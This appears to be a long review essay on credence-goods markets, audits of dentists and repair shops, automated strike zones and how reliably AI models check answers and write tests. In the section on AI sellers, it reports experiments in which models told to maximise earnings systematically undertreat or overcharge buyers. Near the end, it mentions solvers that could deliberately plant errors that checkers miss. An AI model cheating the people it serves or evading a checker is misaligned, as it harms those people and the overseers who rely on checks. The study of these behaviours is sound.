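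Riley (2017), in *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers*, reports a later experiment with 400 rides in which Athens drivers also charged more when they knew somebody else would pay the fare. Together with the Austrian result, this suggests that sellers notice who has a reason to look closely at the bill.

Researchers can't plant a fault in a patient's teeth, so they have to choose a patient whose case they already understand. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one man with the same X-ray to 180 randomly selected Swiss dentists. He had slight decay confined to the enamel. Swiss dental guidelines advise against filling such decay, and four dentists who worked with the researchers agreed. Even so, 50 of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs.

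The right answer here rests on expert opinion, so it is less certain than the answer in the computer study. A dentist who recommended a filling might dispute the guidelines. But the recommendations also contradicted one another. They ranged from one filling to six and covered 13 different teeth in total, so many of these dentists must have been wrong whatever the correct treatment was.

The audit can't show how many of the dentists were dishonest. Dentists who could offer an earlier appointment were more likely to recommend a filling, as one would expect if some were trying to fill empty hours. But less competent dentists may also have fewer patients. Henry Schneider's earlier audit of American garages had the same problem, since incompetence may explain some of the needless or missing repairs.

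Audits independently test a group of sellers, not any one customer's bill. They also tend to use cases with a clear answer, and sellers may behave better or worse when the answer is less clear. Gottschalk and colleagues could not study undertreatment because leaving a patient without care he needed would have been unethical.

### Liability

Among the possible substitutes for checking, liability has the strongest laboratory evidence. In the basic market, sellers with liability always solved the buyer's problem, even though they still overcharged 75% of the time when they had the chance.

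That guarantee was easier to provide in the laboratory than elsewhere. The software had a record of each buyer's problem and didn't let the seller choose an inadequate repair. Outside the laboratory, a customer has to complain, and a court has to decide whether the repair failed. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a patient can't easily prove that a pain persists, and that recovery may depend on what the patient does after treatment.

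Liability is therefore most useful for results that are easy to see, such as whether a computer starts. It does little against overtreatment, since an unnecessary filling may cause no trouble for years. It could even encourage overtreatment, because a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis and afraid of a lawsuit has a reason to do too much.

### Second opinions

The dental audit gives some idea of how much a second opinion could help. Suppose this patient had visited two of the 180 dentists, chosen at random, and accepted a filling only if both recommended one. Both would have done so about 8% of the time, compared with 28% for a single dentist. The two would have disagreed about 40% of the time, and the patient would at least have learned that the treatment was debatable.

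This calculation assumes that neither dentist knows about the other. It also covers only a patient who needed no filling. Someone with serious decay might lose a tooth by waiting for two dentists to agree.

Telling the seller about another opinion seems to help much less. In half of the visits, the dental patient said he had sent his X-ray to an internet service and was waiting for its diagnosis. This did not significantly change how often dentists recommended fillings.

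Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues tried a stronger version at 103 German computer shops in *On the value of second opinions* (2020). They damaged two memory modules in each computer, a fault an expert should be able to diagnose in ten minutes. Some customers only asked for a repair. Others added that another shop had found a hardware problem, and a third group said the other shop had called the problem irreparable, which was false.

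| What the customer mentioned | Successful repairs | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| No other opinion | 25 of 33 (76%) | €189 |
| A hardware problem | 23 of 34 (68%) | €212 |
| An irreparable hardware problem | 27 of 34 (79%) | €242 |

The differences in repair rates could easily be due to chance. Prices averaged about 20% higher when customers mentioned another opinion, though the increase was statistically clear only for those who repeated the false diagnosis. Bindra and colleagues suggest that the shops may have thought these customers were ignorant, or assumed that someone on a second visit would accept any proposal.

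A 2016 laboratory experiment by Mimra, Rasch and Waibel found that second opinions made the market more efficient. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the field studies, which tested whether sellers behave better when a customer mentions another opinion, not whether customers choose better after comparing two diagnoses. Until somebody tests that in the field, the safest policy is probably to get a second opinion without mentioning the first.

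### Separating diagnosis from treatment

A dentist who recommends a filling is usually the one paid to do it. If one person made the diagnosis and another did the work, the first would have no financial reason to exaggerate.

The most direct evidence comes from Fangwen Lu's audit of Chinese hospitals, which Gottschalk and colleagues summarise. The audit varied whether test patients had insurance and whether they planned to buy the prescribed drugs at the hospital. Doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients, but only when they would profit from the sale. In Japan, where many doctors both prescribe and sell drugs, Toshiaki Iizuka found that the profit on each drug influenced what doctors prescribed.

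Separating diagnosis from treatment also has drawbacks. Dulleck and colleagues cite a study of heart disease by Christopher Afendulis and Daniel Kessler, who found that combining the two raised spending but under some conditions also improved patients' health. Someone who has examined a patient may treat that patient better. Separation also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and it fails if the person who diagnoses is paid for each referral.

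### Reputation and the buyer's own knowledge

Reputation depends on buyers noticing when a seller has cheated them. Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran ran experiments that correspond to a version of Dulleck and colleagues' market in which every problem is major. A buyer who receives the minor repair in that version always finds out, so the repair is an experience good. Reputation had a large effect in those experiments. It had a much smaller effect when half of the problems were minor and some cheating went unnoticed.

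Low prices may also weaken the effect of reputation. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, found more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed, even though sellers could build reputations. In a field audit of garages, Schneider found that concern for reputation had no effect on the service.

Online ratings are a more promising form of reputation because they combine the experience of many customers. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter tested whether customers benefit from ratings of repair shops and from diagnosing the fault themselves. According to Erlei, only the ratings improved outcomes. Ratings are an imperfect version of the track record that Goldman recommends to novices, because customers can report the price and whether their computer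 works, but not overtreatment they didn't notice.

Some buyers know enough to do part of the check themselves. Gottschalk and colleagues describe audits by Janet Currie and others in which test patients with flu-like symptoms visited Chinese hospitals. When patients showed they knew about the misuse of antibiotics, the share prescribed antibiotics fell from 64% to 39%. General knowledge was enough because antibiotics don't cure flu in anyone. Deciding whether a particular tooth needs a filling requires looking at that tooth, so reading about dentistry would help the patient less.

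### When the buyers and sellers are AI systems

Two recent studies put AI systems into the same market. In Erlei's experiment, when there were no rules, 66% of human buyers were willing to buy from human sellers, but only 44–50% were willing to buy from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI system that Erlei had told to maximise the seller's earnings. The system always did the minor repair, so their caution was justified. With liability, about 78% of buyers were willing to buy from each type of seller.

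Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used copies of GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. In single-round markets, every buyer bought when sellers were liable. In 16-round markets without liability, sellers with no stated goal, or with instructions to maximise their own earnings, chose undertreatment for 87–100% of major problems. This held whether or not buyers could see which repair they received or recognise the seller. Buyers mostly looked for low prices and gave little attention to which repair was more profitable for the seller.

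When Erlei and Meub instead told the sellers to care about fairness or about the total earnings of both sides, undertreatment fell to 13% or less. This suggests that letting buyers see the seller's instructions could be another substitute for checking. Erlei tested this by letting human sellers hand their decisions to an AI system and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, sellers who chose a generous one attracted more customers than selfish sellers did, and the market became much more efficient. The gain disappeared when the goal was hidden from buyers.

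Buyers in this experiment could rely on the researchers to report the goals truthfully. In an ordinary market, a seller could announce a generous goal and give the system a selfish one. Somebody would have to inspect the instructions and confirm that the system follows them. That may be easier than judging each repair, but most buyers still can't do it themselves.

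## Attempts to write an implicit standard down

Letting buyers read a seller's instructions helps only if the instructions state what the buyers want. People often struggle to write that down, even for work they can judge quickly. Some of their knowledge may be tacit, like the right amount of grease for the Glasgow group's thread. But many implicit criteria seem easier to state than that. Companies that use AI systems have a strong reason to try, because a program can apply a written criterion to thousands of answers that nobody has time to read.

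### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool to help people write down their standards for an AI system's outputs. The user picks criteria, such as a word limit. While a second AI system drafts several automatic checks for each criterion, the user marks some outputs good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the checks that best match those marks.

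Nine people who build products with large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. The outputs came from a model told to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them in a sentence, without treating hashtags as entities.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and describe two forms. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of mistake they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper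 nouns.

Another participant noticed that some outputs dropped the # sign from "#Nike" and listed Nike as a company, and wasn't sure whether this broke the rule about hashtags. Two others disagreed about this. One wanted the model to take nothing from a hashtag, while the other only minded the # sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the # sign and so suited only the second participant.

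One participant twice gave an output a bad mark just to be consistent with earlier marks. Anyone who later used those marks as a standard would have mistaken them for the participant's real opinion.

Drift may mean that people are working out what they wanted all along, or that they are adjusting what they want to what they have been shown. The hashtag question looks like the first, because the instructions were ambiguous and the participant hadn't thought about it before. The change from "all" to "most" looks more like relaxing a standard because the outputs kept failing it. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria might never settle, however long people spent grading, and compare this with courts, where new cases keep raising new questions. Their sessions were too short to test that. Researchers could give two groups different outputs to grade, then have both grade the same new batch.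 If people disagreed more with the other group than with their own, their criteria would depend on the examples they had seen.

There is already some evidence that evaluators fit their criteria to the answers they see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria for AI answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching from experts, lay people who had sought help from such experts, and five AI models. Each group wrote criteria twice, first from the question alone and then after seeing answers. The criteria drifted, and in the second round all three groups converged on features present in the answers.

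This convergence is weak evidence that they had found the right criteria, because they could all have picked up the same features from the answers. If a diet plan for someone with kidney disease never mentions the disease, a person who starts from the plan may ask only whether the recipes are clear and the portions sensible. The experts in the study often thought of requirements from the question alone, which is a good reason to write a first list before seeing any answers. Keeping that list also lets others see what changed later and ask why.

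### Do written criteria match the judgement behind them?

Shankar and colleagues also tested how closely a finished set of checks reproduced human marks. Two of them marked 84 sets of notes that a model had extracted from doctor–patient conversations, and 100 product descriptions that it had written for online shoppers. They then gave EvalGen a short list of criteria and 16 of their marks for each task. The last column below follows from their figures:

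| Task | Good outputs before checking | Good outputs that passed | Bad outputs that passed | Good outputs among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical notes | 68% | 90% | 67% | 74% |
| Product descriptions | 51% | 61% | 27% | 70% |

The checks on product descriptions were useful, though they rejected 39% of the good descriptions. The checks on medical notes passed two-thirds of the bad notes. The criteria for the notes were simple, such as leaving out anything that could identify the patient. Either the automatic checks misapplied these criteria or the two researchers had marked some notes down for reasons they hadn't listed, but the figures can't show which.

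A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) lets programming instructors build one by demonstration. The instructor corrects a piece of AI-written feedback on a student's program, and the system infers a rule of the form "when this happens, change the feedback like that". The instructor can edit the rule before applying it to feedback for other students.

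Sixteen instructors tried this and a simpler version with criteria in ordinary language. With the new system, the final feedback satisfied 91% of the instructors' own criteria, compared with 57% for the simpler version. Their accuracy at correcting faulty criteria rose from 32% to 77%. This may be partly because the rules could refer to the student's code as well as the feedback. When Tang and colleagues watched ten instructors work without this help, about 70% of 178 decisions involved looking at both. The same comment could be right for one student and wrong for another, so a rubric covering only the comment's wording would have missed what the instructors were judging.

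These results compare the feedback with each instructor's own criteria, so they don't show whether two instructors would agree more often or whether students would learn more. A rubric can easily produce agreement if it has every marker count something, such as the comments in a program, but that count may have little to do with whether the student understands the program. A better test would be to give a rubric to a random half of the markers, have everyone mark the same work, and compare both sets of marks with the students' results in a later exam.

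### Answer keys with answers missing

Writing an answer key requires anticipating the answers people might give. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* tested whether AI models that are good at judging single answers can also do this. In the simplest experiment, a model saw 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version it judged each word separately, and in the other it listed all the words that fit.

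The score was F1, which combines *precision*, the share of listed words that belong, with *recall*, the share of belonging words that the model listed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If five words fit the rule and a model lists four words, three of them correct, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 0.67. The 14-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen2.5 scored 0.76 when it judged the words one at a time but 0.48 when it listed them.

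The same model scored 0.999 when it could write the rule as a short program and let a computer apply it to the words. So it understood the rule but made mistakes working out everything that followed from it. Models also did much better when they could reason before answering. GPT-5.1's score for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, almost as high as its score for judging.

However, the experimenters had stated the rule in the question, so the model only had to translate it. Someone who wants to write down an implicit standard doesn't yet have a rule to translate.

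Tests for computer programs are closer to that situation. The models read a description of what a program should do and wrote a suite of tests for it. The researchers ran the suites on 1,560 correct programs and 904 faulty ones. Suites by the four sizes of Qwen2.5 accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs, although the same models scored 0.74–0.90 when they judged the programs directly. Suites by two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 36% and 44% of the correct programs.

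The usual fault was a wrong expected answer. Suppose a program should count the vowels in a word, and a test says that "onomatopoeia" has seven. It has eight, so the test rejects every correct program, along with most faulty ones. The Qwen2.5 suites caught at least 94% of the faulty programs, so they would have looked effective to a customer who tried them only on bad code.

Reasoning helped less here than with the word lists. On a sample of 80 problems, it raised the share of correct programs that Claude's test suites accepted from 49% to 79%. GPT-5.1's suites went from 39% to 32%, a drop that could be due to chance. Newer models may do better, but the difference between these two is a reason to measure each model before relying on its tests.

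### Why reviewers miss what is missing

To test whether a second reader works as a safeguard, the researchers took 240 correct keys, each listing words that can express a given meaning. They either added two wrong words to a key or removed two right ones, then asked models to correct it. They also included intact keys to see how often the models changed a key that needed no correction.

| Reviewing model | Planted wrong words it removed | Missing words it restored | Words it added to each intact key |
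|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models were about six or seven times as likely to catch a wrong word as to restore a missing one. The largest restored more, but mainly by adding words to everything. (Some of its additions may have been good ones, since the dictionary database behind the keys is incomplete.)

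A reviewer can test a wrong word by asking whether it belongs, but to find a missing word, the reviewer first has to think of it, which the key's author failed to do. Proving that no tour was shorter than Helsgaun's was hard for a similar reason.

Even when GPT-5.1 could see the rule and the full list of 15 candidates, it restored 64% of the missing words but also added words to 54% of the intact keys. It therefore had at most a slight ability to notice omissions, but its removals of wrong words clearly exceeded its false alarms.

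If reviewers mostly strike things out, each round of review removes wrong answers from the key without making it more complete. Students who give unusual but correct answers lose marks as a result. Few of them will know that the key is at fault, so complaints are an unreliable way to find its omissions.

### Testing the tests

A better safeguard is to run each test suite on a program known to be correct and discard the suite if it rejects that program. Before this filter, the suites rejected 58–92% of correct programs, depending on which model wrote the suites. The surviving suites rejected 5% or fewer, but only 5–39% of suites survived. The filter also can't detect suites that are too lenient. Among the surviving suites written by the weakest model, a quarter accepted every program they were run on.

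The researchers saved many of the suites by running the known-correct program on the inputs in each failed test and replacing the model's expected answer with the program's. For one set of suites, this raised the share that survived from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still caught about 95% of the faulty programs. The model had therefore chosen good inputs but given the wrong expected answers for them. Most of the suites that couldn't be saved this way required an error message in situations the description never mentioned.

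Both remedies require a correct program, which may be exactly what the customer is trying to get. A single worked example is easier to obtain but catches fewer bad suites. False rejections also rose, from 4–6% to 8–16%, when the researchers tried the repaired suites on correct programs by other families of models, because the suites had picked up accidental features of one way of writing the program. If a customer doesn't care about the order of a list but the known-correct program happens to sort it, a repaired test may require alphabetical order.

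### When 3.14 counts as π

Even a correct answer key can leave unclear which answers count as the same. Suppose the key has 1 + π and a student writes 1 + 3.14. This is wrong in a pure mathematics exam, but probably fine in a question about how much fencing to buy.

Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, try to learn such conventions from a checker's mistakes. They start with an AI model that compares answers with a key, and 5,000 examples that already have labels of "correct" or "incorrect". The system then improves the checker in four steps:

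1. It groups the cases in which the checker repeatedly disagrees with the labels.
2. For each group it writes a "rule card", which states when the rule applies and when to leave the decision to the AI model, with examples and near-miss counterexamples.
3. It turns a card into code if the comparison is exact enough, and otherwise into advice in the model's instructions.
4. It runs any new code on the whole collection and rejects the rule if it causes a new error.

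The finished checker averaged 93.05% accuracy on four other collections of labelled answers. The same AI model with the standard instructions averaged 91.03%, so the method removed more than a fifth of the errors. Most of the gain came from the code, since better instructions alone raised accuracy to only 91.29%.

"Right" here means that the checker matched the labels. If the people who labelled the examples had carelessly accepted 3.14 in pure mathematics, a card could record that as a convention. But anyone can read the card and object to it, which is much harder when the convention exists only inside an AI model. The gain on new collections also suggests that at least some of the conventions are shared, rather than quirks of the first 5,000 examples.

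Zhao and colleagues had a label for every case, so they could count how often a written rule changed a verdict. An organisation that replaces its judges' habits with a rule usually has no such labels. Baseball has something close to them, because cameras recorded where pitches went before the rule changed.

### Turning the strike zone into a rectangle

Baseball already had a written strike zone, but umpires enforced a somewhat different one. Major League Baseball (MLB) could tolerate the difference until it decided to let players appeal calls to cameras, which need exact boundaries.

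Finding them took several attempts in the minor leagues. The rulebook's zone is a solid block of space above home plate. Baseball America's *The Automated Strike Zone Is Slightly Different At Triple-A in 2023* (2023) reports that walks, which send a batter to first base after four balls, rose sharply in 2021, when the camera system judged pitches where they crossed the front of the plate. In mid-season, MLB cut three and a half inches off the top of the zone, added two inches on each side and moved the measurement to the middle of the plate.

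MLB also tried a three-dimensional zone, but umpires usually don't call a strike when a pitch only clips the bottom of the zone at the front or the top at the back. Athol Daily News quotes MLB executive Morgan Sword as saying that the zone umpires have always called is not a rectangle. ABC News' *MLB will test robot umpires at 13 spring training ballparks* recounts that MLB lowered the top of the zone from 56% of the batter's height to 51%, then raised it to 53.5% in 2024. In effect, the league adjusted its definition partly according to which calls people would accept.

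The version that MLB (2025) adopted for the major leagues is a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate. It is 17 inches wide and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, or from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground for a six-foot player. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle. The league then also needed a standard way to measure height. Newsday reports that it planned to measure players without shoes between 10 a.m. and noon, because people get shorter as the day goes on.

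The system overturned 54% of the calls that players challenged in 2026. Catchers, who watch from behind the plate, won 59% of their challenges, compared with 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers, according to KSL. Players now have the kind of track record Goldman wanted for experts, and one manager has acted on it. The Dodgers' Andy Pages lost 14 of his 25 challenges in the regular season, and his manager banned him from making more after he lost another in the playoffs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026).

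An overturned call is one that didn't match the rectangle. Often the umpire misjudged the pitch and would have admitted it. But umpires have traditionally been reluctant to call a strike on a pitch through a corner of the rectangle, which is a strike under the new definition. The 54% includes both kinds of call. It may also include some measurement errors. Defector's *What Is A Strike* (2026) puts the system's margin of error at about a sixth of an inch, and the system's call stands even when a pitch is closer to the line than that.

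The old zone depended on things the rectangle ignores. Under the rulebook, a batter who crouched had a lower zone, but the rectangle is based on standing height, which doesn't change when he crouches. Umpires also tended to favour whichever side was behind. In *The Strike Zone We (Think We) Want*, Paine cites research showing that the zone grew when the pitcher had thrown three balls and no strikes, and so was one ball away from giving up a walk. It was also 36–42 square inches larger with two outs than with none. No rule required umpires to vary the zone this way, and some may not have known that they did.

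Umpires have since changed how they call pitches. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* (2026) compared the first weeks of the 2025 and 2026 seasons and mapped the area where a pitch was more likely than not to be called a strike. For a six-foot batter, that area shrank from about 454 to 439 square inches. The decrease was likely between 8 and 22 square inches. Umpires called strikes on 41% of fastballs up to four inches above the new upper limit, down from 54%.

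Challenges explain almost none of the shrinkage. When FanGraphs restored the umpires' original calls on the challenged pitches, the zone had still shrunk by about the same amount. Umpires were applying something closer to the new definition before anyone appealed. The zone also seems to vary less with the count of balls and strikes than before, though the evidence for that is weaker. Walks rose to 9.8% of plate appearances in the first month, according to NBC Sports' *Players say MLB’s robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone*, but pitchers usually have more trouble in cold weather, and they may adapt to the smaller zone.

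### Recovered or replaced?

A written rule captures the judges' implicit standard if they accept its results on cases that weren't used to write it. The judges will sometimes contradict the rule by mistake, but they should recognise the mistake when they review the case. If they stand by their own verdicts instead, the rule expresses a different standard, however precise it is.

The amount of disagreement gives some idea of which has happened. If a judge departs from their own usual verdict 10% of the time, a perfect written version of their standard would match 90% of their yes-or-no verdicts. A rule that matches only 75% must differ from the judge's usual verdicts on about 19% of cases, and that difference would remain even if the judge concentrated better. Researchers can use repeat readings, like those in the wine and biopsy studies, to estimate how often the judge lapses.

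The order of these steps matters because of criteria drift. A judge who has seen the rule may start to agree with it, as the umpires did, so researchers should collect the judge's verdicts before anyone writes the rule. When they later ask the judge to reconsider the disputed cases, they shouldn't reveal which verdict came from the rule. It is too late to collect new verdicts this way from baseball umpires who have spent a season under the new system, but the records of their earlier calls remain.

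Outsiders can use such records to measure how far the verdicts have moved, but not to decide whether the movement was a correction. That depends on what the old standard was meant to be, and someone needs the authority to decide that. A customer can say whether a written brief captures their taste. When a programmer uses a known-correct program to repair a test suite, whoever supplied the program has settled the doubtful cases, perhaps without realising it. A mathematician's formal statement can also express a different question from the one intended, as happened with Erdős's problem, but in that case a 1996 paper stated the harder question.

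People who write a new rule and also have authority over the old one may prefer to call the change a correction. When MLB announced the challenge system, its commissioner, Robert Manfred, spoke of correcting missed calls. That is a fair description when an umpire calls a ball on a pitch through the middle of the zone. But when a pitch clips a corner where umpires rarely called strikes, calling it a ball is a mistake only because the league chose a rectangular zone. MLB lists the members of the committee that made this choice as six owners, four players and one umpire.

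## AI work checked against answer keys and against human acceptance

Researchers can measure an AI system by scoring its work against a fixed answer key, which gives a definite result whether or not anyone likes it. Or they can ask people who would use the work whether they would accept it. The same system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Seventy-five searches to find, eighteen to check

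BrowseComp is a collection of about 1,200 questions whose answers are hard to find online. One is to name a 1992 video game from a series whose first game got into a famous record book and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Someone starting from these clues has thousands of games to consider, but someone who already has a title can look up each clue and reject the title as soon as one fails.

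Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, compared finding an answer with checking one by counting how often a model used its search tool. On BrowseComp, the model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. The gap was smaller on GAIA, which took less searching. There GLM-4.5 needed 17.4 calls to find an answer and 10.6 to check it, while another model, K2, needed 6.2 and 5.8.

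These figures measure only how much work checking takes, and a checker that approved every answer without looking anything up would do the least work. But the checks also improved the answers. When GLM-4.5 tried each question eight times, its most common answer was right 35.7% of the time. Increasing this to 32 tries took about 560 more tool calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Checking the original eight answers and weighting them by the checker's confidence took only about 100 more calls and raised accuracy from 35.7% to 45%.

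Much of the difficulty was in picking out the right answer rather than finding it. GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once in 32 tries on 67% of the questions, so a perfect checker could have raised its score considerably.

### Checkers that approve almost everything

The steps of a proof can't be checked against an answer key, so *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used mathematicians' judgments as its reference standard. Three leading models of the time wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and a team of mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking them. The mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps separately, gave no credit to a step that depended on an earlier mistake, and judged 58% of the steps correct.

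Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models mark the same steps. They published two kinds of average for each model, from which one can work out roughly how often it passed correct steps and caught incorrect ones:

| Checker | Correct steps it passed | Incorrect steps it caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |

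The weaker checkers recognised correct steps at least as well as the stronger ones, but only because they approved nearly everything.

The three models also marked their own solutions. The share of steps a model marked the same way as the mathematicians was consistently higher than the share it had got right. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving.

This is a low bar, however. A model that approved all of its own steps would agree with the mathematicians on exactly the steps it had got right, so the two shares would be equal. If s is the share of steps that are correct, then

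agreement = s × (share of correct steps passed) + (1 − s) × (share of incorrect steps caught)

A checker beats s, the score for accepting every step, if it catches more wrong steps than it rejects right ones. On the full collection, where s is 58%, GPT-4.1 agreed with the mathematicians on about 63% of steps even though it missed six of every seven errors. The comparison with s therefore shows that the models noticed some of their own mistakes, but not that they do so reliably.

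Having the same model check an answer repeatedly doesn't help much. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes of up to 16 quick verdicts from one small model and found no meaningful improvement, whereas letting it reason for longer helped considerably. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports similar results for overall marks. In one case, a model gave the same solution 7 in all 16 gradings, when the human mark was 5. Across the whole test, a majority vote of 16 grades was slightly worse than a single grade. Voting cancels out random errors, but nearly all of these errors went in the same direction. For example, once a model treats a mistake as a typo, it tends to give full credit.

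### Checking by a different model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured something closer to what a user wants to know, which is how much better the answers become after a checker has filtered them. They call this the *verifier gain*:

gain = share of passed answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The checker in the earlier contractor example raised the share of good answers from 50% to 64%, a gain of 14 percentage points. A checker who passes every answer has a gain of zero, however many of those answers are right.

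Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from having another model in the same family check them, and most from having a model in a different family do so. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more often it accepted wrong answers. This is what one would expect from Goldman's argument about second experts.

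Self-checking may also have gained so little because some models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by one family of models and 73% by another, but in only 1–2% of those by two older families. For the first two families, another check mostly repeated what the model had just done.

The benefit of filtering also depended on the subject, and was larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions of fact. If a model doesn't remember which treaty ended a war, judging a proposed answer is as hard as producing one, unless the model can look the treaty up. The BrowseComp checkers did well on factual questions partly because they could look things up.

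Freivalds' method is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues say there is none and Zeng and colleagues make much the same claim. The method saves little on matrices small enough for a language model to multiply in text, and the model would have to apply it unprompted, but the limit there comes from how the models check rather than from the task.

More recent models still make different mistakes from one another. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 on judging whether AI agents had met written criteria. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for programming. In programming, GPT-5.4 was too strict, often treating optional conditions as compulsory, while the other two sometimes failed to notice that an agent had skipped steps.

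Low overlap doesn't prove that the errors are independent. If two checkers each got 20% of cases wrong independently, both would be wrong in about 11% of the cases where at least one was wrong. But the overlap is small enough to make a second model worth consulting. When a strict checker and a lenient one disagree, the user still has to decide which kind of mistake would do more harm.

### Do the results conflict?

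*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* seems to contradict all this. It tested several families of models on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, and found that the models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks.

A single model could produce all of these results. Suppose it answers 90% of exam questions correctly and, when checking answers, passes 95% of right ones and rejects 60% of wrong ones.

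- On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its verdicts are 77.5% accurate, so it is worse at checking than at solving.
- If it filters the answers of a weaker model that is right half of the time, the share of right answers rises from 50% to 70%.
- If it filters its own answers and has the same pass rates, the share rises from 90% to about 96%, a much smaller gain.
- Each check may take a quarter of the searches that finding the answer did.

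Percentages for solving and checking are also hard to compare because random guessing gets 25% on four-option questions but 50% on judging whether an answer is right.

The difficulty of the problems also affects how a model's checking compares with its solving. On easy questions, its solving accuracy may be so high that its checking accuracy can hardly match it. On olympiad problems, its solving accuracy may be very low. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 completely correct solutions out of 72, so its checking accuracy didn't have to be very high to exceed its solving accuracy.

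The studies disagree more about whether to call checking "easier" than about what models do. They agree that models are better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* adds that models often overlook a small error in an otherwise correct solution, and that giving them explicit criteria makes their verdicts more accurate. For someone deciding whether to add a checker, it is more useful to know how much the checker improves results and what it costs than whether models check better than they solve.

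Most of these figures come from 2025 models. Newer models are much better at mathematics, but their work may not be easier to check. Although strong models are better checkers, their mistakes are also harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues found that on the hardest problems, a strong checker may be little more useful than a weak one.

### Saving the experts' time

Even if a model's approval isn't enough to accept an answer, it may be good enough to decide which answers an expert should read. Most AI attempts at hard research problems fail, so without a filter, experts could spend nearly all their time reading bad proofs. But a filter that rejects the only good proof is worse than no filter.

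Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore start by limiting how many valid solutions the filter may reject, for example to 5%. Within that limit, the filter should reject as many invalid solutions as it can. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, the number an expert has to read for each valid one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − share of invalid solutions rejected) / [p(1 − share of valid solutions rejected)]

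The OSVerify method checks a solution in two steps. A model first looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in each quarter. Next, it judges separately whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or serious. One serious error is enough to reject the solution.

Christiano argued, against Wentworth, that a flaw is easier to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Nie and colleagues found some evidence for this on research problems from First Proof. They estimated the chance that a model would score a bad item as more suspicious than a good one at 68% when the items were whole solutions and 90% when they were specific suspected errors.

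The table shows what this could save. The rejection rates come from tests of one model on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, with a 5% limit on rejecting valid solutions. The last column assumes that one solution in twenty is valid.

| Filter | Invalid solutions rejected | Solutions read per valid one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| A vote of 16 verdicts by the same model | 38% | 13.3 |
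| OSVerify | 70% | 6.9 |
| OSVerify, after training the model to judge errors | 90% | 3.1 |

The benefit was smaller on First Proof's research problems, where the trained version rejected 62% of invalid solutions. On average across the tests, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions experts would have had to read after a vote by 46%, or by 57% with training.

Nie and colleagues set the filter's threshold using valid solutions from the same test. A real user would need some solutions already known to be valid, and the 5% limit might not hold for a new kind of problem. The method also has no guarantee against a solver that deliberately writes errors the model tends to miss.

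It can still find errors that people want to know about. Nie and colleagues applied it, with stronger models, to 11 of OpenAI's mathematics papers and found a significant mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. This is a better test than a score against an answer key, because nobody had listed the errors in advance.

### Keys that reject good work

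Answer keys are most convenient for computer programs, because a test can run in seconds. But a test can require something the customer never asked for, as happened with the tests that AI models wrote for other programs.

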